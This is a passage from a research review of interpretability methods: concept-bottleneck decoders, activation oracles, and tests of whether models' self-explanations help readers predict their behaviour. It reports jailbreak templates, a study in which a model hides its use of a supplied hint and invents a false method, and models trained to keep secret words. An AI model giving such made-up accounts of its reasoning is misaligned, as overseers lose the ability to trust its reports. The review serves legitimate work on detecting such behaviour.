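The suffix is what a person wrote next, which may not be what the target would have written. This is awkward because, in their announcement, Huang and colleagues base the method on checking predictions against a model's observed behaviour. They tried training the decoder to match the target's own next-token probabilities and expected this to help, but the results were slightly worse.

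Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, work on similar decoders without a bottleneck. They object that predicting web text may require knowing the preceding text but not much about what the model is thinking. When they switched to text the target had written, the score on their benchmark rose only from 0.244 to 0.274.

### Questions about the user

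In a second stage of training, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user. The data come from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Each example begins with a system message that reveals something about the user, such as that she is a woman. The user then asks a question to which this is relevant. Choi and colleagues sampled the target's replies and had another language model judge from each reply what the target had assumed about the user. They kept an example only if the target's assumption matched the system message and was more likely with that message than without it.

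Huang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed at this stage, so the questions could not influence the concepts. They trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. The encoder reads only the activations at the user's message. In one example, the user asks about brain fog and difficulty concentrating, which reveals little about gender, so the decoder has to rely on information the target carried over from the system message.

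The main comparison was with *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trains the same kind of decoder on the full activations. With little pretraining, the Predictive Concept Decoder did much worse than LatentQA. From 36 million pretraining tokens onwards the two were about equal, although the Predictive Concept Decoder received 16 concepts per token while LatentQA received all 4,096 numbers in the activation.

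This test can't show whether the decoder reads the target's assumption or just the system message, because the filtering removed every example in which the two differed. Choi and colleagues got better evidence by testing a decoder without a bottleneck on real conversations. Its answers matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender the target seemed to assume 73% of the time.

Choi and colleagues edited the target's activations to change the decoder's answer, then checked whether the target's behaviour also changed, to test for causes as well as correlations. The behaviour changed reliably only when the decoder read all of the target's layers, and the Predictive Concept Decoder reads only one layer.

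### Scoring a concept by predicting when it is active

A concept is at first a direction with no description, so researchers have to work out what it responds to. Huang and colleagues did this with a pipeline from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The pipeline collects the passages in which a concept is most active, and a language model describes what they have in common. A second model, the *simulator*, then receives only the description and predicts how active the concept will be in new passages. The concept's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. This is a test of simulatability, with the concept in the role of the target model and the simulator in the role of the reader.

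The difficulty of such a test depends on the passages. If a concept responds to the name "Luis", the description "Spanish names" will probably do well against random web text, which contains few such names. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a stricter version, in which the inactive passages resemble the active ones in meaning. The description would fail if the inactive passages included some about people called Carlos, because it fits them too.

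Huang and colleagues compared the Predictive Concept Decoder's concepts with those of *sparse autoencoders*, which also keep only a few concepts per token but learn them by reconstructing the activations. The decoder's concepts scored higher when trained on less than 36 million tokens. With more data, autoencoders that kept 50 concepts per token overtook it, largely because the decoder's scores began to level off at around 100 million tokens. Allowing the decoder more concepts didn't help.

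To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders to preserve the target's output probabilities instead of its activations. These levelled off too. They suggest that predicting outputs may be too easy, so the encoder soon stops learning anything new from it. They used the version trained on 72 million tokens for their other experiments.

The best autoencoder's concepts were easier to describe, but a decoder trained to use them did poorly on the questions about users. So the concepts that are easiest to describe aren't necessarily the most useful for prediction.

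### Jailbreaks, hints and implanted concepts

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues put 50 harmful requests into three jailbreak templates and kept the prompts that worked. They gave the decoder concepts from the prompt, but not from the reply, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. An answer counted as "awareness" if it named the harmful request.

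On a template that hides the request in a story about a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time, while LatentQA and the target model, when asked, each succeeded less than 30% of the time. On another template, which splits the request into separate words, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though the decoder had never trained on unrestricted activations.

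"Awareness" overstates this result. The dream prompt contains the harmful request word for word, so a decoder could succeed by recovering text that anyone can read in the prompt. Every prompt in the test had also produced a harmful reply, so the results don't show whether the decoder can tell when a jailbreak will fail.

In the second case study, the target had to give a prime number, such as the 9,973rd. The prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told the target to pretend it had worked the answer out. The target didn't know these primes without the hint, so it must have used it. When asked how it got the answer, it usually invented a clever method. The decoder mentioned the shortcut far more often than the target did. It did best with the bottleneck removed, and LatentQA came second. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder had little success until it had trained on 72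 million tokens. Here too, the decoder may have recovered the wording of the prompt, since one of its answers repeats the phrase "top-secret shortcut".

The third case study rules out that explanation. Huang and colleagues took 58 concepts, such as oceans and trumpets, and wrote a pair of short passages for each, one about the concept and one not. They added the difference between the two passages' activations to the target's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder named the implanted concept much more often than LatentQA or the target did, and by the end of training it did so about as well with the bottleneck as without. Since "Hi." doesn't mention any of the concepts, the decoder must have got them from the activations. The experiment didn't test whether the decoder could predict the target's behaviour.

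With its bottleneck removed, the Predictive Concept Decoder has the same design as LatentQA but usually did better, so training with a bottleneck seems to produce a better decoder. However, removing the bottleneck also removes the list of concepts, which makes the decoder less useful to anyone who wants an explanation.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why an answer that has passed through the bottleneck explains more than a bare prediction. First, the encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer and has to summarise the activations in general. Second, the decoder gets information about the target's activations only through those concepts, so anyone can trace its answer to a limited set of concepts and inspect them. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the paper, writes in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*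 (2025) that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve a theoretical problem about how networks store information.

The bottleneck ensures that everything the decoder learns about a particular prompt comes through the concepts, but the decoder may still use a concept differently from how its description suggests. The decoder receives directions and scores, while the person checking its answer reads descriptions that another model wrote afterwards.

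Researchers have studied this problem in *concept bottleneck models*, which are typically image classifiers that first predict concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use them to predict the species. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training requires each part of the bottleneck to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information, in the worst case the entire input. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that models could perform well even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task, because the concepts' numerical scores carried much more information than the concepts themselves.

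*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for such leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, or 10% with ten classes. One existing design leaked strongly because its final stage could predict the class from the concepts' continuous scores.

The Predictive Concept Decoder also passes on continuous scores, and it trains its encoder and decoder together, which can encourage leakage. Its bottleneck can also carry a lot of information. At each token, there are about 2<sup>196</sup> ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, whereas about 2<sup>17</sup> possibilities are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. The choice of concepts at a single token could therefore, in principle, encode 11 tokens of the prompt, even without the scores. A simple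 linear encoder is unlikely to use all of that capacity, but leakage would need only a fraction of it. The list is also long for a person to check, since a prompt of 50 tokens can produce up to 800 entries.

In one of the paper's examples, the system message implies that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. Huang and colleagues list concepts relevant to the user's gender that are described, with some qualifications, as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", though neither name appears in the messages. Both are men's names, so the directions for these concepts may respond weakly to anything male, and the descriptions may cover only the passages where they respond most strongly. But a person who saw these descriptions without knowing the answer might think the user was called Jeff, or dismiss the descriptions as noise.

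One could test how much the descriptions leave out by giving them to another language model as text and asking it the same questions. If that model did much worse than the decoder, the decoder would be relying on something the descriptions don't convey.

### What the decoder may already know

The decoder is a copy of the target, so it was trained on the same text. If the concepts include a person's name, the decoder could answer a question about that person using what it learned in training.

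*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested LatentQA on questions from earlier evaluations of similar methods, such as which currency a country uses. LatentQA answered 64% correctly from Llama's activations, and an ordinary Llama model given the text instead scored the same. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that LatentQA found anything in the activations beyond the text.

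Next, they taught a target model facts about invented people and asked LatentQA about those people. It got none of the answers right, although the target had learned them. They then taught the facts to the decoder instead and had it read the activations of a target that had never learned them. It answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had few possible answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar problem with topics that Chinese models censor, where the decoder answered mostly from its own knowledge.

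Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues didn't test a decoder with a bottleneck, but a bottleneck might not prevent the decoder from substituting its own knowledge for the target's. A concept that identifies a person may be all the decoder needs to answer from what it already knows. This substitution is visible only when the decoder and target know different things, for example after the target is trained further.

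### Legal liability

*Predictive Concept Decoders* examines 50 harmful requests that Llama refused, typically citing the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half of the decoder's answers gave legal liability as the reason for refusing. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and "circumstances of responsibility". Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence that the model's representations include legal concerns, because a different process produced the descriptions.

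The evidence is weaker than it looks. The question suggests self-interest as one of only two options. The concept's description also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests, and interpreting the 48 would require a count of those. The concept's presence also doesn't determine the decoder's answer, since the concept was present in nearly every case but the decoder mentioned liability in only half. The two pieces of evidence aren't fully independent either, because the decoder based its answer on concepts that included this one.

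Even if the concept represents the law, it may not be why Llama refused. Many of the requests are for help with crimes, such as printing fake money. A model that recognises them as crimes will probably have something about the law in its activations, whatever makes it refuse. The content of the request would then produce both the legal concept and the refusal, as in the barometer problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why a refusal occurred, and in their announcement they say only that concern about liability "may also play a role". One way to start testing this would be to suppress the concept inside Llama and check whether it still refuses.

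That kind of evidence exists for another of their examples. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. In earlier work, Kevin Meng and colleagues had suppressed neurons related to dates, and Llama's errors went away. That experiment, rather than the decoder's answers, makes the case for dates much stronger than the case for liability.

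## Scoring written explanations by how well they help a reader predict

Another way to test whether concern about legal liability made Llama refuse would be to tell a reader about the supposed concern and ask them to predict which new requests Llama will refuse. If the explanation is right, that reader should usually predict better than one who wasn't told about it. The same test works for any written explanation, including those that models write about themselves.

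### Predicting with and without the explanation

Researchers record the target's answer to a question and an explanation of that answer, then pick a counterfactual input. A reader sees the original question, the target's answer and the counterfactual input, and predicts how the target will answer the counterfactual input. The reader then predicts again with the explanation in view. The researchers then run the target on the counterfactual input to check both predictions.

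The difference in accuracy is the uplift. Harry Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest improvement that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the share of predictions that are correct. If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation closes a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. The same ten points would close only a fifth of the gap for a reader who started at 50%. The score is negative if the reader does worse with the explanation. It is unstable when the reader is already right nearly all the time. If a reader makes only 10 errors in 200 predictions without the explanation, two more correct answers raise the score by 0.2.

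The reader needs to see the target's original answer for both predictions, or the explanation will get credit for what that answer reveals. Mayne and colleagues found this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset. When they hid the original answer for the first prediction, this model had the largest gain in the Qwen 3 family, because one answer reveals a lot about a model that nearly always repeats it. When the reader saw the answer for both predictions, its normalised gain was the lowest of the 18 models in the study.

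### Explanations that contain the answer

Label leakage is a problem when the reader has to predict the target's answer to the same question the explanation is about. If a chatbot explains a refusal by writing, "I declined because I can't help with this," any reader can predict the refusal without learning what caused it.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a reader can predict the target's answer from it without seeing the question. By this measure, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% on a task of judging how two sentences are logically related. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason often points to its conclusion, but they want to know whether the explanation contributes anything else.

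Their solution is to calculate the average uplift U separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(U_{\text{leaking}}+U_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The ordinary uplift is 29 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is 20 because it weights the two groups equally. This weighting is a drawback when nearly all the explanations leak. If 97 of 100 do, the other three determine half the score.

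Explanations can also make a reader's predictions worse. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The human-written explanation is only "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The reader predicted the answer correctly from the question but got it wrong after seeing the explanation.

Asking readers to predict the model's answer to a counterfactual input avoids the simplest kind of leakage, in which an explanation just states the answer to be predicted. Readers already know the model's original answer, so an explanation that repeats it gives them no new information.

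### Precision and generality

An explanation may apply to many other questions or to almost none, so Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) score explanations on both *precision* and *generality* in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Precision is how often such expectations match the model's answers, and generality is the variety of questions the explanation applies to.

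To measure them, Chen and colleagues have a language model write questions related to the explanation. Readers then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, using their own common sense to fill gaps. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. Let C be the set of questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x) the implied answer to question x, and o(x) the target's actual answer. Then

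$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=o(x)],\qquad \text{generality}=1-\text{average similarity of two questions in } C$$

One of their similarity measures is the share of words that appear in both questions, ignoring very common words. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. An explanation that applied only to these two questions would have a generality of 0.67.

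Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Muslims don't commonly eat pork, but then wrote that it was not hard to find pork belly there. People who rate explanations for accuracy and logic might approve of the first answer, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between such ratings and precision. Explanations that a model wrote before answering were not much more precise than those it wrote afterwards.

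To check that their measure could detect bad explanations, they made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because the explanations argue for the rejected answer. It doesn't show that the measure can detect a wrong reason for the answer the model chose.

The 80% is also hard to interpret because the study didn't measure how well readers could predict without the explanation. The questions are written to fit each explanation, so two explanations with the same precision may have been tested on questions of very different difficulty.

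### A benchmark where explanations did not help

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) included that control, and in its results, revised in 2025, no kind of explanation beat it on average. The benchmark has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to safety, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions include phrases that don't appear in the training questions. None of the questions has an objectively correct answer. If they were about calculus, a text that taught calculus could help a reader predict a competent model's answers without explaining anything about the model.

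The reader was GPT-4. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions and the probability that the target would answer yes to each. In the other conditions, it also saw an explanation for each of the ten. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds:

- a similar question to which the target responded differently
- the target's own step-by-step reasoning
- the words with the highest attention weights
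- the words with the highest scores from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method

The score was the KL divergence between the target's probabilities and the reader's, so lower is better. For a target with 3 billion weights, the average was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For one with 7 billion, it was 0.08 without and between 0.08 and 0.10 with. Explanations had larger effects on some topics, in both directions. On questions about sycophancy, the contrasting examples reduced the divergence for the smaller target from 0.19 to 0.15. On questions about situational awareness, the larger target's own reasoning increased the divergence for that target from 0.12 to 0.27.

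To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a formula they could describe accurately. A rough description of what mattered reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions. They were generally less accurate than GPT-4, and explanations didn't clearly help them overall either, although some explanations helped on hiring decisions.

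These results are evidence against the four methods as used on two small models from 2023. They are weaker evidence against explanations in general. The control was demanding, because a reader who has seen ten of the target's answers to similar questions already knows a good deal about its behaviour. The explanations were also about those ten questions, not the one the reader had to predict.

### Larger gains with newer models

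Mayne and colleagues gave readers just one of the target's answers and found that explanations helped them predict every model tested. The 18 targets included models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets. Some asked the target to predict whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. For six datasets, the counterfactual input was another entry that differed in one or two features, such as age or salary. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

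Five language models served as readers. Their average accuracy without explanations ranged from 64% to 75%, depending on the target. Explanations written by the target raised it by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Small Qwen models had the lowest gains, but gains didn't otherwise vary consistently with size. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, had the highest gain.

No reader could have reached a normalised gain of 100%, because the target models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting the most likely answer would give a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains from the two models' explanations were almost the same, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but they were 46% and 38% of the estimated maximums, respectively.

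The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made readers' predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

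Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across ten of the models. But the definition doesn't require that any reader would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may merely have failed to help.

The explanations that the Qwen models gave to users helped a reader predict more than the reasoning those models wrote before answering, even though the reasoning was over five times as long. One possible reason is that the prompt for the explanation asked for the important features, while the reasoning mixed them with other details.

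### People as readers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that explanations improved people's predictions much less than those of language models. The target models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model reader by about 0.31 and a stronger one by about 0.15. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning.

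The language models' gains may partly come from guessing more often. These readers could decline to predict when the information seemed insufficient. Without explanations, the weaker reader's accuracy on one type of question was only 0.405, which is worse than tossing a coin and suggests that declining counted as an error. An explanation that led it to guess more often could then raise its score while providing little useful information.

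In the human test, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 without explanations to 0.634 with them, a normalised gain of about 5%. The test had 100 questions of each of seven types, so the improvement is around 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand model behaviour, but the explanations made people much more confident and hardly any more accurate. The reasons people gave for their predictions suggest how this can happen. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. In cases like this, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

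Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the next question. They were less useful when the next question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned.

The language models were also poor substitutes for these people. On the same questions, a language-model reader made the same prediction as the human reader only about 60% of the time, with or without the explanation. Chen and colleagues had better results with GPT-4, which agreed with people on a similar set of questions almost as much as people agreed with each other. However, their readers judged what an explanation implied, a more constrained task than predicting what a model will do.

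### Highlighted sentences and written reasoning

The test can also compare different kinds of explanation, including attributions put into words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations for three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each model, they found the sentence or word whose removal most affected its answer and inserted it into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also asked the models for explanations. GPT-5 mini then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer.

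| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Short explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

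Some of these differences probably come from the reader. For Llama, naming the most influential word as well as the sentence nearly halved the gain, although it removed no information. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the sentence added 3.9 points with or without the word. Step-by-step reasoning kept much more of its gain with this reader, at 17.9 points.

A bigger problem is that the printed instructions for the reader include the two questions and the target's answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage would therefore supply facts the reader needs to answer the second question. Even a random sentence from the passage added about 4.5 points for Llama. The most influential sentence added far more, but it may also be more likely to contain relevant facts.

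This is a new form of leakage, in which the explanation reveals the answer to the counterfactual question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the explanation, the passage doesn't mention this office. The reader therefore correctly predicts that the target will call the question unanswerable, perhaps without learning anything about how the target works.

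To test how much of the gain was specific to the target model, Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's behaviour. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions about Llama and an average of 18.2 to predictions about the other two models. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

### Explanations of longer outputs

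Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small pieces and predict each piece separately. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, the reader expects both in its summary of another article that contains them. Precision is the share of the expected pieces that appear:

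$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{number of pieces of the explanation found in the new output}}{\text{number of pieces in the explanation}}$$

When people checked the pieces, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical explanations were also less general because they depended on the details of a patient's symptoms. A small change, such as a new caffeine supplement, could reasonably lead to different advice about chest pain.

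Limpijankit and colleagues write that the explanations help users predict summaries better, but they do not report how accurate predictions are without the explanations. Almost any reader would expect a news summary to include the key event, so the high precision may come more from the predictability of summaries than from the explanations. The medical scores are also less reliable because the language model that split the explanations into pieces did so correctly only 57% of the time.

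### How the reader affects the score

The same explanations can get very different scores from different readers. These are the results for the five readers Mayne and colleagues used, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
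| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two stronger readers gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Normalising reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. A strong reader may already have worked out much of what the explanation says. Trained explanations also didn't help strong readers on CHIVE, a dataset for testing predictions about edited prompts. A score from a weak reader is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation contains anything a stronger reader couldn't infer, though it may still be the right score if the intended users are weak readers too.

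Readers' assumptions about language models also matter. Without explanations, all five readers too often predicted that an edit would change the target's answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. This improvement of 18.4 points is larger than the overall improvement of 11.9 points, so the explanations must have helped less when the answer did change. The same was true of the other four readers.

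A general remark such as "this model doesn't change its mind easily" might have corrected some of these errors. It would be a useful extra control because it contains no reason for any particular answer. Readers can also have the opposite habit. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, explanations mostly made language-model readers less likely to repeat the target's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

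### How the choice of counterfactual inputs affects the score

In that study, people without explanations were right 82% of the time when the counterfactual question changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. A test made mostly of the first type would leave little room for explanations to help. Which question types made the best tests also depended on the reader. Questions with added background facts were a good test for the weaker language model, but the stronger one could already predict many of the answers.

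Questions that are too far from the original can test knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model's explanation for why a hummingbird weighs more than a pea compares their weights. The reader then has to predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader could understand the explanation and still be unable to predict that answer, because it doesn't mention the weight of a dollar bill. In their own data, Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain fell as they allowed more features to change.

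They also object to edits that produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, so they used real entries from the datasets. Using real entries makes the test more relevant to ordinary use but makes some false explanations harder to catch.

### When a false explanation raises the score

Suppose a target model uses only salary to predict whether employees will leave. It predicts that a badly paid junior employee will leave, and gives her being junior as the reason. This explanation is false, but junior staff earn less in most companies, so a typical counterfactual employee who is senior will also be well paid. A reader who relies on the explanation will therefore correctly expect the model to predict that this employee will stay.

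Suppose a model's output depends on salary, but the explanation names job level. If the two change together in eight of ten counterfactual inputs, and only one of them changes in the other two, a reader who trusts the explanation will predict eight outputs correctly. If the same reader would have got six right without it, the normalised gain is 0.5. An explanation that named salary would have scored 1. The false explanation scores lower than the true one, but nobody could tell from the 0.5 alone that it was false, because a true explanation of a more complicated model could get the same score.

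Inputs where only the job level or only the salary changes are the most informative for finding out which of the two the target uses. Mayne and colleagues, however, give an executive on a low salary as an example of an unrealistic edit to avoid. Leaving out such cases is reasonable when the goal is to predict how the target will treat real employees.

Experiments with swapped explanations suggest that this is a practical concern. Mayne and colleagues replaced each target's explanation with one that a model from another family had given for its own, identical answer. The substitutes had a normalised gain of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the targets' own explanations. They kept 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the family. Some may have been true of the target by coincidence, since different models can give the same answer for the same reason, but calculating the score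 didn't require checking whether they were.

The targets' own explanations were still better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude cited her pay, position, age and education. When the counterfactual input increased her time at the company and her education, the two models gave different answers. All five readers predicted correctly from the target's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

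This advantage, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to privileged access, shows that the explanations contain something specific to the target. They may describe how the target reached its answer, or they may only state its general opinions about why employees leave, which would help a reader predict its other answers even if those opinions did not affect this one.

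## Testing interpretability tools by predicting the effects of prompt edits

The tests of written explanations mostly used questions researchers had written for the purpose, such as whether an employee on a different salary would leave. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of behaviour in ordinary conversations, where nobody knows the causes in advance. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which language models look for odd behaviour in a target model and edit its prompts to find the cause.

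They then used the results to test three interpretability tools that turn a model's activations into words. If a tool's output explains a behaviour, reading it should help someone predict which prompt edits will change that behaviour.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
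2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
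4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and CHIVE keeps the investigations with high scores.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two parameters, max and min. It picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

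Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake 57% of the time. Renaming only max cut the error rate to 17%, so the mistake seems to depend on seeing the two names together. Adding a comment that explained what the numbers really did barely helped, and the error rate was still 73%.

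### Turning experiments into test questions

The investigator also writes an explanation of each behaviour. Many of these explanations probably leave out a cause or get one wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as true and score readers only against the measured results of the edits.

Each test question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. For example, renaming the parameters of randomNum changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Leaving out the edits in between makes random variation in the target's responses less likely to produce a wrong label. The false claims are plausible too, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

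Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims about behaviour with no clear cause, edits whose results they couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a second target, Qwen3-8B.

Each reader, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, sees the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One reader has only the transcript, while each of the others can also consult one of the tools up to five times.

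### Three tools that read activations

The first tool is a sparse autoencoder. The reader chooses up to 32 tokens at a time and sees the 15 most active features at each token, with a short description of each feature.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It works like LatentQA's decoder but learns from more varied tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and nearby words to predict. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

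The third tool is the *natural-language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into a passage of English, and a second model turns the passage back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed activation close to the original. The score is R², calculated for activations instead of outputs, and the study's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

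A high score doesn't mean that the English description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders' descriptions often contained false claims about the target model's input text, and more training didn't reduce the rate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, but they also found that long training can make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

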